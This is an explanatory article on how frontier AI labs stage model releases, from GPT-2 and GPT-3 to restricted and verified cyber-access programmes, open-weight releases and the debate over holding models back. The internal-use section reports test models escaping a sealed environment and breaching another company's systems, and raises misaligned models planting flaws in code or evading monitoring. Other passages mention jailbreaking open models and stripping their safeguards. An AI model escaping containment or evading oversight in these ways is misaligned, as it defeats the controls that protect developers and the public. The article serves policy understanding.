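# How frontier AI labs stage model releases and measure their real-world effects

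## What it means to release a model in stages

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They seldom release a new model to everyone on the day they finish it. Typically, a lab tests the model, lets a small group use it, watches what that group does, and then decides whether to admit more people or allow more uses. This process is called staged release. OpenAI adopted the term in 2019 for GPT-2, a program that could write a few coherent paragraphs of English, and much of the vocabulary used today dates from that release.

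### Weights, APIs and products

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them, and GPT-3, which followed a year later, had 175 billion. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

A lab can publish that file, which makes the model open-weight. It can instead keep the file on its own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send text to the model and get text back. Or it can build a consumer product on the hosted model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, so that people can use the model without knowing how to program.

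The most important choice in staging a release is whether the lab publishes the model's weights or hosts the model itself. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains the difference in terms of information and tools. Weights are information that people can inspect and copy, and they are also a tool for anyone with a suitable computer. A hosted service lets people use the tool without giving them the information. The lab can monitor how people use the model, limit how often they query it, close accounts, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. It can do almost none of this once it has published the weights. It cannot take them back or stop recipients from sharing them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safety features.

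OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it and Microsoft had disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. With the weights, those groups could have run the models on their own machines without going through OpenAI.

Hosting protects a lab only while the model's weights stay private. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). Hosting also has a drawback for honest users, because the lab can change the model without notice. Someone who runs a local copy can keep the same version indefinitely, which matters to a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment.

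### Steps with a decision between them

Staged release means making a model available in steps, to more people or for more uses, and deciding after each step whether to continue. OpenAI said in a May 2019 update to *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that the purpose was to give people time to assess the models, discuss what they mean for society and "evaluate the impacts of release after each stage".

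Some other practices look like staged release from the outside. A lab that holds a model for three months and then opens it to everyone has delayed its launch. It may learn from tests in that time, but it learns nothing from use. A lab that admits customers in batches as it finds enough chips to serve them is limited by computing capacity, and it admits the next batch regardless of how the last one used the model. Permanent restriction also differs from staged release, because the lab has no plan to widen access. In 2023, Solaiman gave Google's Imagen and DeepMind's Gopher, which their makers announced but kept in house, as examples of fully closed systems.

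Outsiders often cannot tell whether a lab has a waiting list because it lacks chips or because it is not yet confident in the model. It helps if the lab says beforehand what would make it stop the release. OpenAI did so in August 2019, when it planned to publish the full GPT-2 within a few months but warned that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version it had just released, could change the plan.

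The steps themselves can run along several lines:

- **Size.** A developer can publish small versions of a model before large ones. Licences can follow size too: Alibaba gave the smaller models in its Qwen2 family permissive terms and the larger ones stricter terms.
- **Audience.** Access can begin with a lab's own staff or with research partners. In a restricted preview, a stage that labs used for some models in 2026, only chosen organisations may use the model.
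- **Permitted use.** A lab can allow experiments and still require its approval before a customer puts an application in front of the public.
- **Place.** Labs open their services in some countries and not in others.

A developer can also release a model's components in stages. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing the research papers and general architecture first, then an API, and the weights last. Developers can reverse a stage, too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused its own staff's limited access to a model after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access after adding safeguards.

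### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, which MIT Technology Review put at about 8% of the full size, and promised to revisit the decision in six months. It began to use the term "staged release" only in May. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Its early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. During this period it also shared the larger versions privately with outside researchers.

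OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), presents staging as a way to allow time to analyse risks and benefits between releases. The company used that time to study misuse, how credible readers found the model's text, and whether software could detect it.

OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse so far. It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code and no actual cases, and it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was possible. They fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on text they chose, and got it to produce propaganda for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions.

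A Cornell team found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of GPT-2's samples, as a disinformation operation would, so the 72% reflects a human and a model working together. The team later had readers rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of ten, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small gain between the last two made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. OpenAI could measure what the next release would add before making it, which is how the definition intends staging to work.

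Detection went less well. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. To see why, suppose a website has 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, and a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It will flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 written by people, so about five flags in six will be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it will wrongly flag about ten.

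It is doubtful that the staging did much to protect anyone. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and before November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI said it went ahead with the last stage mainly to give the field a test case of the whole process. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academic researchers had thought the original fears were overblown, and that some suspected a publicity stunt.

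### GPT-3, 2020

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and gave access to the hosted model in stages. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API: selling access would pay for research, few organisations could have run such large models themselves, and the company could respond to misuse. It could not adjust access to an open model that "turns out to have harmful applications".

OpenAI opened the API in June 2020 as a private beta, a trial for approved users. Before a customer's application could go live, OpenAI reviewed how open-ended it was, who would use it and how the customer would handle misuse. OpenAI ended the waiting list for developers in supported countries in November 2021, but production-scale applications still needed approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021).

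OpenAI learned from those stages how people misused its model. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors who had tried to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected or had not expected to be so common. It had prepared for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It had capped the length of the model's output because it feared long misleading articles. A pilot with longer text then showed that the cap had made little difference to rule-breaking, which no laboratory test of the model alone would have revealed.

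### Structured access and the gradient of release

Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access, a controlled interaction in which the user gets the model's abilities without the means to rebuild or alter it. It needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from getting around those limits by retraining or copying the model.

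GPT-2 does not qualify by that standard, and Shevlane classes its release as selective disclosure. Withholding information about a general-purpose tool does not separate its good uses from its bad ones. The smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at writing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it. Microsoft researchers had the same problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They were worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not get any replies from it unless they found a substitute for the code online, which gave them the complete chatbot.

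Solaiman, who works at the AI company Hugging Face, described the options in 2023 as a gradient with six levels. Levels further down the table let outsiders study more but leave the developer with less control.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, perhaps not even the news that the model exists | Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Part of the system now, more later | GPT-2 |
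| Hosted | A place to type inputs and read outputs | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Queries from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All components, including training data | BLOOM |

The second row, staging, differs from the other five levels because it is movement between them. A model can stay at any of the other five permanently. Solaiman's own examples show this movement. GPT-2 would count as downloadable today, and OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 went from hosted to API access after seven months.

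A model's position on the gradient is also a poor guide to who can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a developer has made available from what people can access, and divides access into resourcing (the hardware and money a user needs), technical usability, and utility (which includes the languages a model handles well). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download in 2025, but running it took at least eight specialised chips, at a cost of about $200,000. Far more people could use a closed model with a good chat interface, including malicious people with few technical skills. Access in this sense is more useful for predicting harm or benefit than a model's position on the gradient.

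In nearly all staged releases, the developer decides who gets more access and when. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly so that outside auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering finding. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators run the access tiers.

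OpenAI later called its approach iterative deployment, which it defined in 2024 as "gradually putting increasingly capable AI into people's hands" and helping society adjust. Each step is a new model, so a lab could give every new model to everybody at once and still be deploying iteratively, without staging any single release. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI contrasted this principle with its "outsized caution" over GPT-2, which it attributed to an old belief that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at every kind of task, would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, disagreed. He said that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that nobody's caution had been based on expecting a sudden leap. The 2019 announcement supports his account of the motive, since it lists concerns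 about fake news, impersonation and spam but doesn't mention such a leap. However, OpenAI initially refused to release the full model and began the staged release only three months later.

### What changed because of the release

Whoever decides on the next stage of a release needs to know what effect the last stage had. Counting what people do with the model doesn't measure that effect, because they might have done much of it without the model.

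A model's uplift is how much more a person can do with it than with the other means available to them. Suppose a woman follows a chatbot's instructions and fixes a dripping tap in 30 minutes, when a repair video would have taken her 50. The chatbot's uplift is only the 20 minutes she saved, because she would have fixed the tap anyway. Her neighbour, who cannot follow repair videos and would have paid a plumber, gains more from the same instructions.

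The 50-minute repair is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the model, or without its release. Those two can differ a lot. If the chatbot runs on a model that came out last week, and she would have finished the repair in 31 minutes with last month's model, then only one of the 20 minutes AI saved her is due to the new release.

OpenAI was already reasoning this way in May 2019, when it justified releasing the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 partly by arguing that many others could train something similar. Its evidence on uplift was weaker. Comparing GPT-2's articles with the *New York Times* shows how convincing they were, but measuring how much a propagandist gains requires comparing them with what the propagandist would have written without the model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI came closer to that comparison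 with a similar system called GROVER, whose articles could be more plausible than propaganda written by people.

Once a model is in wide use, it is harder to tell what would have happened without it. By 2022, nearly two years after the API opened, OpenAI knew that some people had become far more productive at copywriting and summarising, and that some jobs had disappeared and others had emerged as a result. But it admitted that it lacked "a good understanding of the net effects".

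## Who gets a model first: internal use, partner previews and verified access

What a lab learns from each stage of a release depends on who uses the model and how much of that use the lab can see. The first users are nearly always the lab's own staff.

### Internal use

Labs use unreleased models to develop AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the main uses as research and engineering, producing training data, evaluating other models, safety research, and maintaining the company's core computing systems. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development, months before most customers could use anything like it.

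During internal use, a model may work close to its own weights and to the system that trains its successors. A model that pursues goals its developers did not intend, or that someone has tampered with, could put exploitable flaws into the company's code or corrupt the next model's training data. An employee could also misuse the model with no outsider watching. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sealed-off test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face's systems, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) recounts. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the incident as one reason to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training.

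Each lab sets its own conditions for internal use. Anthropic, for example, spent 24 hours testing Mythos Preview for misbehaviour before deploying it widely among staff. A lab can log everything its employees and their AI agents do. It can also end access immediately, as OpenAI did when it paused staff use of the long-running model described earlier.

Outsiders see far less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar confidential duty. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they use a model in developing and overseeing others. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the Californian law nor the European code specifies what a company must disclose about these deployments. They would start with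 four facts:

- which worrying behaviours the lab monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees one
- how far its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones
- what safeguards apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to its training system a human expert reviews, and how

They suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. The public would get a summary, because full details could help competitors, or help an attacker or a misaligned model evade the monitoring. Regulators and trusted auditors would get the full details.

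The weakness of any such report, as they concede, is that outsiders can hardly check it without access to the models. But between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Separately, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An accurate published description of that monitoring might not have revealed them, which is a good argument for giving outsiders access as well as documents.

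### Restricted preview: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to organisations it had chosen. The model was general-purpose but unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker into a system. Anthropic did not plan to release it to the public. It set up Project Glasswing so that the companies responsible for widely used software could find and fix their own flaws first.

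Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the device and chip makers Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA; the network and security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model was expensive, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Split evenly among the first fifty or so participants, the full amount would be about $2 million each.

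Partners reached the model through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Neither route required Anthropic to hand over the weights, so it could still cut off a partner's access. Anthropic also learned from what partners told it and one another about using the model at scale.

Choosing trustworthy partners does little good if other people can get in the same way, as seems to have happened on the first day. Bloomberg News reported on 21 April that a few members of a private channel on Discord, a chat service, had gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, using details from a data breach at another company, Mercor.

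On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on a participant's software had to be potentially catastrophic, and each new participant had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that an attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not judge how well it had applied its criteria.

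A week later Anthropic offered existing participants an upgrade, Claude Mythos 5. It released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that flag dangerous requests). Within days both models became unavailable after the US government restricted them, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations first. In August it widened access by restricting what the model could be used for instead of who could use it. Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that Enterprise customers could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches.

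A preview by invitation gives the lab a great deal of power over its customers' industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company without it had to compete with rivals that had it. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced security tools, but it had reached about 200. Invitations could not serve many more, so it needed an application process.

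### Verified access: OpenAI

Verified access, which labs often call trusted access, means looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the lab has checked. Labs offer it because much legitimate security work looks like an attack. For example, a penetration tester has a client's permission to break into its network and find weak points before a criminal does, and may ask a model for the same help a criminal would.

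By May 2026, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme had three levels. Most people used GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders used the same model with fewer refusals. A small group protecting critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive. OpenAI did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the difference through two example requests. In the first, the user asks for a program that demonstrates an attack on a publicly known flaw in widely used web software. A defender might want the program to confirm that a patch works. An ordinary user gets either a warning that the chat has been flagged or a refusal with an offer of something safer, such as a tool that checks whether a system runs an affected version. The verified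 defender gets the working demonstration, including a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on.

The second request is to run the attack against a live website. An ordinary user, who couldn't get even the demonstration, would presumably be refused. The model also refuses the verified defender, but offers to help check systems the defender owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool to carry out the attack and tests it on the practice server. The published request includes a web address but no evidence that the website's owner has agreed to the attack. At this level, OpenAI relies on vetting users beforehand, the limits they have accepted, and monitoring for misuse.

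OpenAI has since brought the programme under the name Daybreak, with two tiers above standard access. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software and checking patches, while Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and controlled research into vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key to sign in. OpenAI asks organisations about their security work and intended uses, and warns that a purchase or contract does not guarantee approval.

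After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and those users must then switch it on for their requests. Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass the access on to customers.

The same tier also unlocks less on newer models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. On GPT-6 Astra it generally does so only inside an organisation that also has Red, and on GPT-6.2 Astra it has no such effect. The most permissive model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval even for organisations in Red, and works only from network addresses they have registered. OpenAI in effect asks for more evidence about the user as the model gets more dangerous, and a defender's existing approval may not cover the latest model.

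Individuals can lose approval, and may have to verify again, if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying key. OpenAI also removed some people from Blue because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply under the current rules, but did not promise to readmit them.

### Verified access: Anthropic

Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, had one level of access until October 2026. It now has three, and they cover Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

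| Tier | Who may apply | What it is for | User limit and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | No default limit for organisations; decision in about two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw | Up to 75 users; two weeks or longer |
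| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 users; in-depth review with the US government |

The checks become stricter with each tier. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must supply proof of a security programme and the team's experience. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An established testing firm can instead show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for the top tier.

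Several rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* would limit the damage from the kind of leak that Bloomberg reported in April. Organisations must replace API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach a model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. In Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. However, applicants only have to attest that they have many of the required security controls, so Anthropic partly relies on their honesty.

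Anthropic also requires data from Mythos models to be kept for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse by verified users. This is a problem for security teams, whose requests may describe unpatched holes in their own systems. Some existing customers are exempt. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative in which automated monitoring runs on prompts and answers stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion and causing physical damage.

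Labs have also introduced verified access for biology, but more slowly than for cyber. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had set up an access programme for Mythos 5.1's biology abilities with the US government but had not yet opened enrolment. By November researchers could apply for advanced abilities through its Life Sciences Verification Program, and vetted life scientists were among those using Mythos 5.2. OpenAI has a programme for selected institutions that hold service agreements with it. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety and security controls among the factors OpenAI considers. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can get in the way of beneficial research. Its biology programme isn't open to people working alone, whereas an independent security researcher can get a first tier of cyber access with a passport and a security key.

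### The order in which GPT-6 Astra reached users

OpenAI combined these stages in September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

1. **Alpha testers.** On 1 September OpenAI said that a small group would have full use of Astra's cybersecurity abilities. It included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, Fortune (2026) reported, but OpenAI would not name them.
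2. **Selected organisations.** On 3 September OpenAI launched the model for a limited set of organisations in Daybreak. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for that day described Astra as "not yet generally available".
3. **Paying subscribers.** On 4 September the rollout reached ChatGPT Plus, the cheapest of the plans in the announcement, though only in Work and Codex, the parts of the product for longer tasks and for programming. Using Astra in ordinary chat required a Pro, Business or Enterprise plan.
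4. **Developers.** API access came after the first organisations had theirs, and members of *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reported its arrival.

For some subscribers, the third step came one day after the second. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explained the initial limit as a way to let businesses address vulnerabilities, but no large company can find and patch its flaws in a day. Those that had tested Astra earlier may have made more progress. An OpenAI spokesperson also cited a shortage of computing capacity, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the rollout "messy", and the company compensated paying users with an extra reset of their usage limits for each day they waited.

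The lasting restriction was on what people could do with Astra. Subscribers got the model with standard safeguards, and most Blue users still had the same safeguards months later. Paying customers could use Astra as a general assistant within days, but its full use for security work remained limited to a small number of vetted organisations.

### Open weights: Kimi K3.1 Pro

A lab can't enforce any of these arrangements once it publishes a model's weights. The Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, so it had 12 days of control over who used the model and how.

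Moonshot built one of its safeguards into the model by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This kind of safeguard has to be in place before the weights are public, because people who download the model can discard outside filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

Restoring missing knowledge takes more work than that, because the downloader must find suitable material and train the model on it, but a capable group could still do it. The method also takes the same knowledge away from defenders, and Moonshot cannot use the public weights to restore it only for verified users.

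This kind of filtering probably has limits. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's skill at security to its general ability to understand and modify complex software. If Kimi's hacking ability has a similar origin, Moonshot could not filter all of it out without making the model worse at programming.

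## The arguments for holding a model back and for releasing it early

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to give defenders time. OpenAI has long argued that a lab finds out what a model does only when people use it. Both companies act on both arguments, but the arguments conflict when a lab decides whether to release a finished model to fifty organisations or to everyone.

### The case for holding back

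The argument for restricting a model like Mythos Preview has five premises:

1. The model would give attackers something they lack.
2. Defenders can use the interval before attackers get an equal model.
3. Nobody makes an equal model public during that interval.
4. The restriction holds, so only the chosen users have the model.
5. The harm averted outweighs the benefits delayed.

Anthropic believes the argument for holding a model back proved correct for Mythos Preview. The company's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that limited release let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before malicious actors had similar models.

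Attackers may not have needed the help. Researchers can already find many of the same bugs without Mythos-class models, often at lower cost, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But whether an expert can find a flaw matters less here than how many other people could, and how cheaply. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen.

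*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) shows how cheaply an open-weight model can build an attack. The researchers gave GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, security fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A victim had only to load a web page for the attacker to be able to read files on the victim's computer.

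Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, accepts that attackers would gain but doubts they would gain much. In April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Responding to such warnings, Lambert argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published the model's weights that month, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. He noted that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed. A few weeks later, after the run of serious vulnerability disclosures known as Black October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

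GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what would have happened in April, because defenders had been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months by the time Z.ai published the weights. A quiet September could mean that the danger was small or that the head start had worked. Lambert's better argument is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone with a Firefox exploit still needs to build a malicious website and get people to visit it.

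### What defenders can do with the time

Defenders gain little from finding a flaw until somebody fixes it. In an invented case, defenders know of 5,000 flaws, fix 200 a month and have a six-month lead. By the time attackers get an equally capable model, defenders have fixed 1,200 flaws, or 24%, and 3,800 remain. The table shows how that result changes with the speed of fixing and the length of the lead.

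| Flaws fixed per month | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 600 (12%) | 1,200 (24%) |
| 400 | 1,200 (24%) | 2,400 (48%) |
| 800 | 2,400 (48%) | 4,800 (96%) |

If the lead halves, defenders have to work twice as fast to fix the same number of flaws. At the original speed, they would need 25 months to fix everything. Holding the model back for a seventh month would add 200 fixes, while doubling the speed for the original six months would add 1,200. A lab in this position would do more good by paying for engineers to fix flaws than by extending the restriction a little.

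The percentage is only a rough guide to safety. If 500 of the flaws are much more dangerous than the rest, defenders who start with those will have fixed them in two and a half months, but an attacker may need only one of the flaws that remain.

The Firefox experiment also shows why a fix shouldn't count as soon as it is published. Until users install it, anyone with a capable model can use the fix to find the flaw. If users in the invented case take a month to install each fix, those from the last month come too late to protect them, and the six-month lead yields 1,000 working fixes, or 20%.

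### How long the lead lasts

The lead ends when attackers can use an equally capable model without effective safeguards. A hosted model from another lab may not end it. GPT-5.5, for example, came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and was nearly as good at hacking, but most people could use it only with OpenAI's safeguards on. Open-weight models are the greater concern because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

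Estimates of how far those models lag behind closed ones vary. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Raschka's estimate uses an index of general ability, while Epoch AI's uses a version of its own index that covers only cybersecurity. When Epoch AI measured general ability in May, it found that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January, so they seem to be further behind in hacking than in most other things.

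The estimates also concern different models. Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights when Epoch made its estimate, so the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160 on the cyber index. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and in April GPT-5.5 scored 162 and Mythos Preview scored 165. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

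Raschka compared Kimi only with publicly available closed models, whereas Epoch included the restricted Mythos Preview. Leaving out restricted models generally makes the lag look shorter. Leaving out Mythos Preview would have made little difference to Epoch's figure, though, because GPT-5.5 also passed GLM-5.3's score in April.

The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights. GLM-5.3 was under five months behind at the end of August, but six to seven months behind when Epoch measured it in October. The lag on the day the weights come out is the useful figure for defenders, because attackers can download the model from then on.

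The clearest comparison of general ability and hacking comes from testing one model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on both. On Raschka's general index, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. In tests of breaking into three simulated networks, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, released in June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). When its weights came out, it was therefore about two months behind in general ability and about five months behind in hacking.

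Even within cybersecurity, estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on the test. In July AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Z.ai's June model, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model from February on short tasks, but on a long simulated attack it got only as far as one from the previous November. AISI thought its results slightly understated the open models' abilities, because it had not tried to get their best performance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model to do well on public questions, so the private results are probably the better guide to how it will do on new problems.

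On this evidence, a lab that restricts a model because of its hacking ability can expect a lead of roughly four to seven months. In the hypothetical case, that is enough time to fix 16% to 28% of the flaws.

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview's lead to have ended by September. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but AISI also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

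Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes too far, because the best closed models were improving too. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch's cyber index, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160. Labs can give defenders a new lead with each model, as long as they restrict its most dangerous abilities.

Labs also have to keep unauthorized users out. Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day. A lab can close an account when it discovers a leak like that, but it has no way to recover stolen weights.

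### Who pays for the delay

Even when restricting a model works, it has drawbacks, mostly for people outside the programme. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, instead of a few closed labs controlling them, as Baptista and Chen of Reuters report. Brett Goldstein similarly wrote in the *New York Times* that Mythos put individuals and smaller teams at a disadvantage.

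Limited access can put countries at a disadvantage as well. The French company Mistral began developing its own model after European banks failed to get access to Mythos. Even so, Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access.

The best reply to the fairness objection is that much of the benefit reaches people outside the organisations a lab chooses. When the maintainer of a widely used browser fixes a flaw, everybody who installs the update is safer, including people with no connection to Project Glasswing. Such updates do not fix the software that a hospital or ministry has had written only for its own use. For help with that software, the organisation depends on a lab choosing it, and the lab has no public duty to choose well.

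Giving everyone the model wouldn't necessarily help that hospital either. An attacker can start using it at once, while the hospital may have no staff free to do so, and an open model may do little to prevent misuse. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The hospital may benefit more over several years, since it can buy a security product built on an open model.

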